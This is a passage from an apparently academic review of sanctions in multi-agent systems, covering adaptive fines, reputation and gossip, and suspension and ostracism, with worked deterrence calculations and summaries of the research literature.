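A validator that signs twice on its own can do little damage. Finalising two conflicting versions of the record requires validators with at least a third of the deposits to break the rules, and they then lose their entire deposits. The formula therefore punishes a coordinated attack far more heavily than an isolated mistake. But it does not distinguish an attack from a shared fault, so if many honest operators ran the same defective software and it signed twice, they would be fined as if they had conspired.

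### Fines that follow the number of violations

Ethereum's formula stays the same until its developers change it. Most designers know much less than Ethereum's developers about what their agents gain from a violation. In *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) observe that a fixed penalty is hard to choose because it may be too weak to discourage violations or so strong that it harms the system as a whole. Several researchers have therefore written programs that adjust fines while the system runs.

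Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira attach a fine, initially zero, to every obligation in a contract. After each step, the institution counts the violations of each obligation. If the count exceeds the number it tolerates, the institution raises that obligation's fine by 0.1. Otherwise, it lowers the fine by 0.01. The tolerated number depends on how many agents had to decide whether to fulfil the obligation. With 1,000 agents in the system and a threshold of 10%, the institution tolerates about 2.5 violations if 10 agents faced the decision, 24.5 if 100 did and 98.7 if all 1,000 did.

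They lower fines whenever they can because fines also discourage agents from signing contracts. In their simulation, each agent has a risk tolerance R and a social awareness A, drawn at random between 0 and 1. It signs only if the highest fine it might face is at most 10R/(1 − R), and it breaks an obligation only if doing so saves it more than 10A/(1 − A). If an obligation costs 10 units to fulfil and agents compare only this cost with the fine, every agent signs when there is no fine, but half of them would break the obligation. A fine of 8 reduces that share to 17%, but 44% of agents refuse to sign. A fine of 10 stops all violations, but half the agents refuse to sign.

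Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 1,000 steps, using several contracts and several ways for agents to reason about them. Fines stabilized in every combination, apart from slight fluctuations. Some agents that thought ahead broke the first obligation because they expected their partner to break the next one. Once the fines on later obligations were high enough, the fine on the first was no longer needed.

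In *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (2011), Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues let agents punish one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their rule raises the penalty by 0.1 if the number of defectors is above a tolerated level and has not fallen since the previous round. It lowers the penalty by 0.1 if the number has fallen or is below that level. The total cost of punishment per round was 10.9 under this rule, compared with 24.4 under a fixed penalty of 5.

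The adjustable penalty also produced cycles. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so defecting earns more whenever the penalty is below 2. As cooperation spread, the penalty fell until defecting earned more again. The number of defectors then rose, and the penalty had to rise again. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's fines fall ten times more slowly than they rise, which presumably limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

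Both rules can also set the fine too low when detection is imperfect. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira assume that the institution detects every violation. Suppose instead that a sensor fails and the pool's detection probability drops from 0.25 to 0.125. The necessary fine doubles from 40 to 80, but the operator now sees half as many overdrafts and lowers the fine. To avoid this, the operator would have to estimate the detection probability separately, for example by thoroughly auditing a random sample of withdrawals.

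### Fines based on past cases

An operator can also look up what worked before. Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar take this approach in a paper in *Preliminary Proceedings of COIN 2007 @ DURHAM* (edited by Noriega and Padget, 2007). Their system, which they call an autonomic electronic institution, changes its own regulations to meet its goals as the population changes. Their example is a road junction without traffic lights, where ten cars must give way to one another under two priority rules. Each car starts with 40 points, loses some as a fine for every detected violation and is expelled when it runs out.

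With full policing, a simulated car obeys a rule half the time if the fine is at or below a threshold that varies between populations, and 90% of the time if the fine is above it. The cars do not weigh costs against benefits. To build a memory of cases, Bou and colleagues simulated seven populations under 108 combinations of fines and police numbers, which gave 756 cases. Each case records the regulations in force, the resulting accidents and offences, and the best regulations for that population. When the institution is missing its goals, it finds the most similar case and adopts the regulations recorded there as best.

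Bou and colleagues tested the system on 15 populations, eight of which were not in the memory, and ran each three times, starting without fines. After one adjustment, 52% of the runs met the target, and after three, 95% did. This is fast, but the task was fairly easy. The populations differed only in their thresholds, so the institution only had to find a fine slightly above the population's threshold. Agents that respond to fines in a way not represented in the memory would be a much harder test.

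### Learning which fines serve the system's goals

A norm may be ineffective or even harmful when everyone obeys it. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) therefore drops the assumption made so far that every violation is harmful. It describes a system that observes whether obeying a norm helps and raises or lowers the fine accordingly.

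The system needs a list of norms and their current fines, which can differ between contexts such as light and heavy traffic. It also needs a record of whether agents obeyed each norm and whether the system met its objectives, and an estimate of the most each type of agent would pay to break each norm. The system trains a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others, on the record. The network gives the probability of meeting the objectives when agents obey a norm and when they violate it.

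If the probability of success is below a target, the system picks the context with the worst results and revises the fines there. Suppose that 40% of drivers break the speed limit, and that traffic flows well 90% of the time when they obey it and 50% of the time when they don't. The overall probability of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. It rises by 0.004 for each percentage point that violations fall, so to reach a target of 0.86, violations must fall from 40% to 10%.

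The system then uses the estimated preferences to turn this change into a fine. For each fine, the table shows the largest share of agents that would have a reason to violate a norm in each of the three populations that Dell'Anna and colleagues tested.

| Fine | Evenly mixed | Mostly compliant | Mostly violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 75% |
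| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To reduce violations to 10%, the system would choose a fine of 3 for the evenly mixed population and 2 for the mostly compliant one. Starting from the current fines, it searches for the nearest untried combination that fits the suggested change. It then enforces the new fines, collects more data and repeats until it reaches the target or runs out of combinations.

Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six ways of choosing how to change the fines, using simulated cars on a two-lane ring road. The objectives were short trips and few halted cars, and the norms were a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Each norm could carry one of four fines in each of two traffic contexts, which gave 256 combinations. The researchers ran 12 experiments with different populations and norms, repeating each one from every starting combination. The share of combinations that met the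 target ranged from 1.2% to 37.5%.

The most reliable method calculated the required changes to both norms jointly. In the hardest experiment, where only 3 of the 256 combinations met the target, it needed 12 revisions on average. A method that calculated the change to each norm as if the other would stay the same needed 52. Trying combinations at random without repeating any would find one of the three after about 63 revisions on average, so Dell'Anna and colleagues' estimate that a random search would go through 98.8% of the combinations is much too high. The best method is about five times as fast as random search, and the worst is only slightly faster. In the easiest experiment, random search would need fewer than two revisions, which left little room for improvement.

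The system depends on accurate estimates of the agents' preferences, and those preferences must not change over time. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences before they enter. But an agent that would pay up to 2 units to speed has reason to declare that it would pay nothing, since the operator might then set the fine at 1. An operator would probably do better to infer preferences from behaviour, although an agent that knows this can avoid speeding for a while to keep fines low.

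Nardin and colleagues raise a more basic objection to several adaptive schemes, including Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's. These schemes require the operator to know in advance what the system as a whole should maximise and whether it is gaining or losing. A city council can decide that it wants short trips, but companies with conflicting interests may not agree on an objective, and an algorithm for setting fines cannot settle that disagreement.

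### When a fine becomes a price

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that, if agents' preferences are consistent, raising a fine never increases the share of agents with a reason to violate any of the norms. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports the opposite effect in a field experiment with people. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for being at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres rose, settled at almost twice its original level, and stayed there after the centres abolished the fine. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

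Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may at first have felt that being late imposed on the teachers' goodwill, then come to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would react to lateness, until the small fine led them to conclude that nothing worse would happen.

The finding does not show that fines in general fail, because ten shekels was a small amount and a much larger fine might well have reduced lateness. Economists usually predict that fines deter, though *Effects Of Monetary Sanctions On Behavior* (2019), a study of library fines, notes that most research in the field has focused on imprisonment.

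Another reply is that the effect depends on what accompanies the charge. Villatoro (2011) cites Ireland's tax on plastic bags, which followed a large publicity campaign. The bags remained legal, but carrying one became socially unacceptable. This suggests that a charge and a social norm can reinforce each other, although we cannot separate the tax's effect from the campaign's because they came so close together.

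In Villatoro and colleagues' simulation, some agents only fined defectors, while others also told them that they had broken a norm. Adding the message cut the total cost of punishment per round from 24.4 to 7.9 with a fixed penalty, and from 10.9 to 4.3 with the adjustable one. But the researchers programmed the agents to give a norm more weight after seeing any punishment, and to increase that weight three times as much if a message came with it. A fine could therefore never weaken a norm in this model, so the simulation supports adding a message but doesn't test whether a fine alone would do harm.

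A program that only maximises its payoff treats every fine as a price. It has no sense of obligation for a fine to displace, so only the second explanation applies to it. Suppose an agent believes that it will be expelled if the operator detects an overdraft, and that it would lose 100 units as a result. If the detection probability p is 0.25, the agent expects to lose 25 units by overdrawing, so it complies. The operator then announces a fine of 20 units as the only consequence. The expected loss drops to 5 units, and the agent starts to overdraw.

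Agents that run on language models may be open to both effects, since their instructions can include following a norm for its own sake. A notice that lists only an amount might lead such an agent to treat the fine as the price of the violation. The operator can easily reduce this risk by stating that payment does not make the overdraft permissible, and by keeping the right to impose a heavier penalty if the agent continues.

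## Reputation loss as a penalty

Fining an agent requires control over its money. Agents without that control can still penalise a violator by warning one another about it. If agent A warns agent B about agent C, C suffers a loss only when B turns down a deal with it, which will not happen if B ignores the warning or cannot manage without C.

*Reputation in Artificial Societies* (Conte and Paolucci) uses "image" for an agent's direct evaluation of another, and "reputation" for a belief about how others evaluate it, which agents acquire indirectly and pass on. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) builds this distinction into a computer system. A belief about an agent's reputation is true if the evaluation is circulating, even if the evaluation is wrong. So agent B can pass on the rumour that agent C overdraws without believing it, and can keep dealing with C because its own experience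 has been good.

Nardin and colleagues also report Chrysanthos Dellarocas's 2006 distinction between two roles of reputation. In its signalling role, reputation informs partners about qualities they cannot see, as TripAdvisor's ratings do for hotels. In its sanctioning role, it deters cheating, because a cheat expects to lose future business. eBay's ratings are the standard example. If an agent overdraws because of a software fault, bad reports about it can serve only the signalling role, since they warn partners away but cannot deter a fault.

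There is some evidence that the sanctioning role of reputation matters in practice. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) studied a change to eBay's rating system that made buyers' ratings less biased. After the change, buyers became more satisfied, but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. This suggests that the sellers who stayed behaved better, because if ratings only revealed which sellers were bad, more accurate ratings should have driven some of them out.

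### How much an agent must stand to lose

Suppose an agent needs a pump to draw from the shared pool and rents from five other members in turn, one each round. If it keeps to its quota, these dealings bring it 6 units a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, all its future dealings are worth 6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 54 units. An overdraft brings it an extra 10 units, and the pump's owner notices one overdraft in four.

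As with a fine, the agent must lose at least 10/0.25 = 40 units when an owner notices, which is about 74% of the 54. In general, if v is the value of one round's dealings, the share that must vanish is

g(1 − δ)/(pδv).

If this value is more than 1, no loss of reputation will deter the agent. The table shows how quickly it rises above 1 as the agent's horizon shortens.

| Agent | Value of future dealings | Share it must lose |
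|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95 | 114 | 35% |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 54 | 74% |
| Discount factor 0.9, leaves after 10 more rounds | 35 | Even 100% is too little |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 24 | Even 100% is too little |

The threat of reputation loss can work on an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 only if the agent has at least 13 more rounds to play. Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, describes two remedies for agents that are about to leave. The community can charge an entrance fee and refund it only to members that leave with a good reputation, which amounts to the deposit that secures a fine. Or it can let members sell their good names when they leave, so that a name keeps its value to the end, but incompetent agents may then buy good names to exploit them.

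Losing a reputation is a weaker penalty when the same parties rarely deal with each other again, just as it is when the horizon is short. If only the cheated owner reacts to an overdraft, and the agent would next have rented from that owner five rounds later, the agent loses dealings worth only 8.7 units. It would overdraw even if the owner were certain to notice. Image alone therefore does not protect the pool, and the owners have to warn one another. Such warnings are even more necessary on eBay, where 89% of buyer-seller pairs in one five-month data set traded only once.

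Bakos and Dellarocas, in *Cooperation Without Enforcement*, compare online reputation with litigation as ways to keep traders honest. According to Dellarocas, they observe that online feedback links small markets that used to have separate word-of-mouth networks, and that this works like an increase in the trader's discount factor. Reputation has no effect below a minimum discount factor, but above it a high level of cooperation appears suddenly. The pump owners are in the same position. Each alone threatens a loss of 8.7 units, which has no effect, but together they threaten a loss of 54.

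All five owners have to refuse to rent to the agent. If only four refuse, it loses 80% of its business, but it then has so little left to lose that it will overdraw whenever it rents from the fifth. The gains from overdrawing bring its total loss below 40 units. The 74% minimum holds only if the agent behaves well in its remaining dealings.

Partners can refuse to deal with an agent that has a bad reputation only if they have an alternative. In the electricity market that Nardin and colleagues describe, a broker wants to change its energy provider after a power cut, but no other provider in the region can supply enough power. However widely it complains, the broker will still have to buy from the same company, so its only real option is to sue. A platform that depends on a single supplier should probably not rely on ratings to discipline that supplier.

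Mistaken reports weaken the threat of reputation loss more than they weaken a fine. Suppose that owners wrongly report 5% of honest rounds and that one report permanently ends all dealings. The agent's future dealings are then worth only 37 units, because it will eventually lose its reputation even if it complies. An overdraft raises the chance of a report by 20 percentage points, so the agent loses 7.4 units on average, which is too little to deter it. To deter it, the owners would have to notice about 32% of overdrafts instead of 25%.

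Human sellers probably don't lose anything like 74% of their business over a few bad ratings. Dellarocas lists 14 studies of how feedback affects sales on eBay, and their results conflict. Negative ratings lowered the price of Pentium chips and gold coins. For electric guitars, they reduced the chance of a sale but not the price of the guitars that did sell. In a controlled field experiment with vintage postcards, a small amount of negative feedback hardly hurt new sellers. Software agents could react much more strongly, since a designer can program them to refuse any partner whose score is too low.

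### Turning reports into a score

To do that, an agent needs a rule for combining its own experience with what it hears. De Lima, Nardin and Sichman (2018), in *Gavel*, use a simple one. Gavel is a software framework for agents that decide for themselves how to sanction others, and it implements the sanctioning process that Nardin and colleagues proposed. In the researchers' test of the framework, agent i computes the reputation of agent j as

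R = W × E + (1 − W) × I,

where E is the share of i's own dealings with j that went well, I is the average of the evaluations that i has received from others, and W is the weight that i gives to its own experience. The score lies between 0 and 1, and i treats j as a free-rider if it is below 0.6. (This R mixes what Conte and Paolucci call image and reputation.)

Suppose 80% of i's dealings with j went well, but the reports average 0.3. With W = 0.5, the score is 0.55, so i treats j as a free-rider. With W = 0.8, the score is 0.7, and the bad reports don't change how i treats j. W therefore determines whether gossip works as a sanction. A high W protects j from mistaken reports, but also lets j cheat each new partner until that partner finds out for itself.

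A cut-off has to account for missed violations. If partners notice only one violation in four, an agent that breaks the norm every time appears to comply 75% of the time, which is above a cut-off of 0.6. Even with perfect detection, an agent can break the norm in 40% of its dealings indefinitely without dropping below the cut-off, and a calculating agent would do so.

### Long records and short ones

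An average over a long record also changes slowly. If only direct experience counts, an agent with 9 good dealings can commit 6 violations in a row without its score falling below 0.6, and an agent with 99 good dealings can commit 66.

Economists have found the same weakness in more sophisticated models, where partners update their beliefs by the laws of probability. In Bengt Holmström's model, which Dellarocas describes, employees work hardest early in their careers, because later on one year's output hardly changes what employers think of them. Martin Cripps and colleagues proved a more general result for partners who observe behaviour imperfectly and see the whole record. A calculating agent that has built up a good reputation will cheat now and then, because its partners will put a single bad outcome down to chance. Over time, they work out what kind of agent it is, and cooperation ends.

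One solution is to publish only recent ratings. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models a market where buyers see only how many good and bad ratings a seller received in its last N transactions. In the model, sellers' cooperation stays high and stable over time, and their long-run payoffs do not depend on N, so publishing one rating works as well as publishing a hundred.

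In Claudia Keser's laboratory experiment with people, which Dellarocas also reports, trade was a little more efficient when participants saw all of a partner's previous ratings than when they saw only the latest. Reputation's two roles, deterrence and revealing character, may explain why this result differs from that of Dellarocas's model. The sellers in the model are all opportunists, so buyers have nothing to learn about their character and ratings serve only to deter. Real people differ in honesty, and a longer record reveals more about how honest each person is. A market of software agents contains both calculating and faulty agents, so an operator could publish a recent score to deter the former and keep a longer record to identify the latter. Neither record helps if an agent can escape it by returning under a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

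### Missing reports and inflated ratings

Every calculation so far assumes that agents report the violations they notice. In the eBay data, buyers rated sellers after only 52.1% of transactions. If the pump owners reported violations at a similar rate, the cheated owner would still refuse to deal with the agent, but the other four would learn of the violation only about half the time. The agent's expected loss from an overdraft would fall from 13.5 units to 8.1, less than the 10 it gains.

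Dellarocas gives two reasons why people report too little. A report is a public good that everyone can use for free, so the person who writes it ignores most of its value. Someone also has to deal with an unknown partner before anyone can rate that partner, and each trader would rather let another take that risk. An operator can remove much of the first problem by requiring software agents to file a report automatically after every deal.

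The operator of a reputation system can pay raters for reports. Christopher Avery and colleagues examined schemes that pay early raters and charge later users. They concluded that a scheme can have any two of three desirable properties (voluntary participation, equal prices for everybody and a balanced budget) but not all three. Paid raters also may not report honestly. Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed rewarding them with scoring rules under which a rater earns most, on average, by stating what it believes. These schemes work if raters act independently, but raters that coordinate their reports can defeat them.

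Of the ratings that buyers did leave in the eBay data, 99.1% were positive, 0.6% negative and 0.3% neutral. Dellarocas points out that this could mean that the system works and few buyers have anything to complain about, or that buyers keep quiet because they fear a bad rating in return. The improvement that Klein and colleagues found after ratings became less biased suggests that fear was at least part of the reason. Inflated ratings also make a fixed cut-off useless, since a seller with 97% positive ratings would be far worse than average in such a market but would pass almost any threshold.

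### Reputation in a different task

An agent's good record in one task may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. An agent that has always kept to a water quota, for example, may never have had the chance to cheat on a delivery. Nardin and colleagues warn that reputation can predict behaviour poorly if agents ignore the context in which it arose, and they cite a method by Simon Miles and Nathan Griffiths that uses the circumstances of each past interaction to judge how relevant it is now. Software agents also pose a problem that human traders do not, because an owner can replace the language model behind an agent while the agent keeps its name and ratings.

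Developers are now building public registries for the reputation of AI agents. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, defines separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. Clients can tag their feedback, so a reader can look up how an agent performed on a particular measure instead of relying on one overall score. A shared registry also lets clients see feedback from others they would never otherwise hear from. But the penalty still depends on clients refusing to deal with a violator, which the registry does not make them do.

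### Gossip compared with material punishment

Two simulations compare reputation with material punishment in a public goods game. In each round, the program sorts agents into random groups, and each agent either contributes 1 unit to a common pot or free-rides. The program triples the pot and divides it equally among the group. In a group of five, a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it loses 0.4 units while the other four gain 2.4 in total.

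Giardini, Paolucci and colleagues (2014), in *Punishment and Gossip*, mixed agents that always contribute with agents that never do and agents that react when more than 20% of their group are known free-riders. Some reactive agents punish by giving up 0.2 or 1 unit to take 2 or 5 units from a free-rider. Others gossip, passing on the names of free-riders in up to ten messages a round. Every agent starts with 50 units and leaves the game for good when it runs out. The researchers tried groups of 5, 10, 25 and 50 agents and ran each setting 20 times for 100 rounds.

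When punishment took 5 units from free-riders, cooperation reached 100% in groups of every size. The effect of gossip depended on how agents used the information. In one version, gossipers sat out a round if their group contained too many known free-riders, though never twice in a row, and cooperation averaged close to 70%. In the other version, they stayed in the group but stopped contributing, and cooperation declined. More gossip made the decline steeper, because each gossiper that withheld its contribution gave others a reason to withhold theirs. Like retaliation in the shared pool, this response to violators also hurts everybody who complied.

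Combining punishment with refusal led to more cooperation than refusal alone. In groups of 25, the combination produced 100% cooperation when the costs of punishing and of being punished were both high.

These figures do not show that punishment deters better than reputation, because the simulated free-riders never contribute, whatever happens to them. A calculating free-rider in a group of five saves 0.4 units a round and would surely contribute to avoid losing 5. The programmed ones carry on until they run out of units, so punishment works here by incapacitation. Gossip cannot have this effect, since a free-rider that contributes nothing never runs out. If free-riders make up a fifth of the population, as they did at the start of the punishment runs, cooperation cannot exceed 80% while they remain, so 70% is only 10 percentage points below the maximum.

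In Gavel, the agents choose between the two sanctions. De Lima and colleagues ran a similar game with 400 agents in groups of five, again with 50 units each and the same costs of punishment. A quarter of the agents always contribute and never sanction, and a quarter always free-ride. The other half sanction free-riders when free-riders make up more than 20% of their group, and half of these sanctioners also stop contributing. Gossip is free but limited to ten messages a round. They ran each setting ten times, for 100 rounds each time.

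The researchers compared two strategies for choosing between gossip and punishment. Under the random strategy, an agent picks one by chance. Under the threshold strategy, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and punishes if the free-rider's reputation is lower than that number. A free-rider with a reputation of 0.5 therefore has a 50% chance of being punished, and one with a reputation of 0.1 has a 90% chance.

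| Strategy | Free-rider loses 2 units | Free-rider loses 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At most 70% cooperation | 100% from about round 70 |
| Threshold | 100% | 100%, earlier than under the random strategy |

De Lima and colleagues conclude that agents do better when they take reputation into account, but more frequent punishment is a simpler explanation for the result. An agent that never contributes soon has a reputation close to 0, so the others punish it nearly every time under the threshold strategy and about half the time under the random strategy. More punishment bankrupts free-riders sooner, and de Lima and colleagues attribute the full cooperation under the random strategy to the free-riders' deaths.

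Gossip also matters less in this game than in Giardini and colleagues' version. Agents cannot refuse to join a group, so a bad reputation does not cause a free-rider to lose partners. It mainly helps others recognise and punish the free-rider. Since the agents never lie, they never punish a contributor by mistake. To test whether agents benefit from choosing between sanctions, the researchers would need to add agents that always punish and let agents refuse partners with bad reputations.

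## Suspension, loss of roles and expulsion

A bad reputation harms an agent only if others refuse to deal with it. An operator that controls access to a system can shut the agent out without taking its money or relying on other members. The exclusion can be partial or complete, and temporary or permanent.

### Degrees of exclusion

Public lenders already exclude companies for misconduct. The World Bank barred one company for two years over collusion and fraud in Madagascar, and another for four and a half years over collusion and corruption in the Philippines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, which reports both cases, proposes three levels of exclusion for software agents. Under soft exclusion, an agent keeps running, but the platform watches it more closely and limits it to fewer partners or a separate low-value market. Under hard exclusion, the platform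 removes the agent for a fixed time or number of interactions. Permanent debarment is for severe or repeated violations. The paper also lists "capability sanctions", which take away something the agent needs for its misconduct, such as a communication channel, shared memory or access to a tool. The paper does not test these proposals.

Together they suggest five degrees of exclusion, roughly from mildest to most severe:

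| Degree | Example in the shared pool |
|---|---|
| Closer scrutiny | The operator catches half of the agent's overdrafts instead of a quarter |
| Loss of a role or permission | The agent may draw on the pool but no longer inspect other members |
| Restricted partners | The agent may trade its quota only with members the operator has approved |
| Timed suspension | The agent may not draw for a set number of rounds |
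| Expulsion | The agent may never draw again |

Partial exclusion is easiest in institutions that attach permissions to roles. If only inspectors may read the meters, the operator can stop an agent from reading them by withdrawing its inspector role, without changing its other permissions. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs such an institution for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Newcomers may only contribute material. Established agents may also review it, and trusted agents may dispute material that the group has already accepted.

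An agent's tier depends on its record. If we ignore the gradual discounting of old evidence, an agent with G good outcomes and B bad ones scores (G + 1)/(G + B + 2). Suppose reviewers need a score of at least 0.7. An agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 0.75 and may review. After three more bad outcomes its score is 0.6, so it can no longer review but can still contribute.

Losing a role prevents only the violations that require that role. An agent that overdraws the pool can keep doing so after it loses the right to inspect others. In that case, the loss can only work as a deterrent, and only if the agent valued the role.

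### How long a suspension must last

Suppose that membership of the pool is worth 6 units a round more to an agent than its best alternative. Its discount factor is 0.9, an overdraft brings it 10 units, and the operator detects one overdraft in four. As with a fine, the agent must lose at least 40 units whenever the operator catches it. A suspension of n rounds, starting in the next round, costs it

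6 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 54 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The agent loses 38.8 units in a 12-round suspension and 40.3 in a 13-round one, so the suspension must last 13 rounds. If closer scrutiny raises the detection probability to 0.5, five rounds are enough. At the original probability, nine rounds are enough for a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95, because it values each missed round more.

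An expelled agent loses 54 units, only about a third more than it would lose in a 13-round suspension, because it places little value on distant rounds. Expulsion will not deter the agent if the operator detects fewer than 18.5% of overdrafts. It will also fail to deter the agent if a rival pool opens and reduces the advantage of membership to 4 units a round, because the agent then loses only 36 units. Removing a role worth 3 units a round takes at most 27 units from the agent, which deters overdrafts only if the operator detects at least 37% of them.

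Mistakes weaken suspension, just as they weaken the threat of reputation loss. If the operator wrongly suspends honest agents in 5% of rounds, it must detect about 38% of overdrafts for a 13-round suspension to work.

### Agents that no penalty deters

Exclusion also works on agents that ignore penalties, because it takes away their access. Consider a faulty agent that overdraws in every round in which it has access. If the operator detects each overdraft with probability 0.25, it catches the agent after four overdrafts on average. Suspending the agent for 13 rounds each time would reduce its overdrafts by 76%, to an average of 4 in every 17 rounds. Expelling it when it is first caught would limit it to four overdrafts in total, on average. A fine would not reduce its overdrafts until the agent ran out of money.

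The right length of a suspension therefore depends on the type of agent. Extending it beyond 13 rounds achieves nothing with the calculating agent described above, but every extra round protects the pool from the faulty one. A faulty agent will be just as faulty when it returns unless somebody has repaired it, so it would make more sense to readmit it once it passes a test than after a fixed number of rounds.

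### When the group needs the agent

A fine moves units from one party to another, whereas exclusion means losing whatever the agent would have produced. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) studies groups in which this loss is serious. It opens with a parable about a tribe that hunts together, where each extra hunter increases the amount of meat per person. Uurguu skips the hunt and asks the others to forgive him, since they will all have less meat if they drive him away, but they expel him immediately.

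Suppose five agents can each work at a cost of 3 units, and each one that works adds 2 units to every member's income. If all five work, each earns 10 − 3 = 7. If one shirks, it earns 8 and the others earn 5. The others can banish the shirker for the next round, but they would then earn 5 each, instead of the 7 they would earn if they forgave it and all five worked. The threat of banishment may therefore not be credible.

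Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's solution is to punish leniency. In their equilibrium, a single vote banishes a member for one round, and the group also banishes anyone who fails to vote against a shirker. A member that tries to spare a shirker loses its own place for a round and gains nothing, because the others will banish the shirker anyway. Banished members return with a clean record.

The threat of banishment works even if everyone knows when the game will end, although that knowledge normally destroys cooperation. All members shirk in the last round, and in this model a group of shirkers loses nothing by being smaller, so they are willing to banish a violator in that round. The prospect of banishment keeps everyone working in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But the model assumes that everybody can see who shirked and that members lose nothing by voting.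 Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that ostracism can enforce norms that leave the whole group worse off.

An operator can avoid the temptation to forgive violators by having software suspend them automatically, but the group still loses their work and the work of honest agents suspended by mistake. If an honest agent has a 5% chance of being suspended by mistake in each round and a suspension lasts 13 rounds, it works for 20 rounds on average between suspensions and is absent 39% of the time. A fine would avoid this waste if the agent can pay and responds to fines. Otherwise, the operator can reduce the waste by withdrawing only the role the agent abused.

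### Ostracism by neighbours

The ancient Athenians could vote to ostracise a man, exiling him for ten years, after which he returned without loss of status. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) describes a form of ostracism for software that needs neither a vote nor a central operator.

Their agents form a network with fixed links. An agent that wants to deal with another must find a path to it through the network, and every agent along the way must grant access to the next step. Both partners sign the record of their dealing. If one breaks a norm, the other can show the signed record to the agents on the path, which can verify it and block the violator. The violator can reach fewer and fewer agents, and once all its neighbours have blocked it, it can reach none. The ban has no fixed length, because each agent decides whether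 to readmit the violator.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the total number of violations cannot exceed the number of links in the network. In a network of 100 agents with 10 neighbours each, the limit would be 500. Because not every agent will enforce norms, they also ran simulations. Violations fell as the share of enforcers rose and as the enforcers became stricter. The number of violations also depended on the shape of the network.

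The mechanism suits norms that a program can check objectively, such as a maximum file size. Signed records also make it hard to accuse an agent of breaking a norm in an interaction that never took place. But Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues treat the agents as black boxes and leave the question of how to motivate them to enforce norms to later work. A calculating victim might not disclose the violation.

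### Why victims may keep quiet

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a permanent ban can give the victim a reason to hide the violation. In its example, Ann, Bob and Carol form three partnerships. Each pair meets at random times, and at every meeting both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of a lowers the player's own payoff by a² and raises the partner's by a + a². If both make effort a, each gains a, but a player who makes no effort while the other makes effort a gains a + a². The third player does not see when a pair meets or what happens. Players can hide past meetings but cannot invent them.

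Suppose an agent values all its future meetings with one partner at ten times the payoff of a single meeting. If only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, then at effort a she compares a + a² from cheating with a + 10a from cooperating, so the two can sustain an effort of up to 10. If Carol learned about the cheating automatically and also punished Ann forever, Ann would have twice as much to lose, and the limit would rise to 20. If Carol learns of it only from Bob, Ann may be able to cheat Carol before he tells her, which lowers the limit to about 13.2.

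But Bob does better by not telling Carol. If he reports Ann, he and Carol exclude her permanently and reduce their own effort to 10, the most that two players can sustain alone. Bob gets 10 now and expects 100 later, for a total of 110. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 13.2, and Bob can cheat her for a payoff of nearly 190. He has the same temptation at every effort level above 10, so permanent ostracism achieves no more than separate threats between partners.

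Bob's incentives change because a banished Ann can no longer punish him for cheating Carol, not because he is afraid of Ann or minds punishing her. Carol doesn't know his incentives have changed, so she still trusts him as much as before.

Forgiveness solves the problem by giving Bob a future with Ann. In Ali and Miller's construction, each guilty player returns after a separate random period. If Bob cheats Carol, he may still be an outcast when Ann returns, so he has more to lose. They prove that temporary ostracism can outperform permanent ostracism if players are patient enough or the group is large enough. With the values used here, four players are enough. The periods have to be separate because the construction brings no improvement if everyone is forgiven at once.

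The argument depends on Bob's ability to hide his meeting with Ann. If a public log shows that they met, and they hold verifiable records of what happened, Bob's silence shows that he is withholding those records, and permanent ostracism works again. If the log proves only that they met, both can claim that all went well. A platform that records the content of every transaction can therefore probably expel agents permanently without discouraging reports. Agents that deal with one another privately have more reason to make their bans temporary.

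Ali and Miller also find that rewarding the player who reports can help, but in symmetric games neither partner can earn more from the partnership than it could under its best arrangement between the two alone. Changing the order of trade may help more. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022), if both sides gain in the short run by cheating, traders report honestly only at low volumes of trade. If only one side gains, the need for honest reports does not limit trade. One way to limit the gain to one side is to have the other move first, for example by requiring buyers to pay before delivery.

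### Returning under a new name

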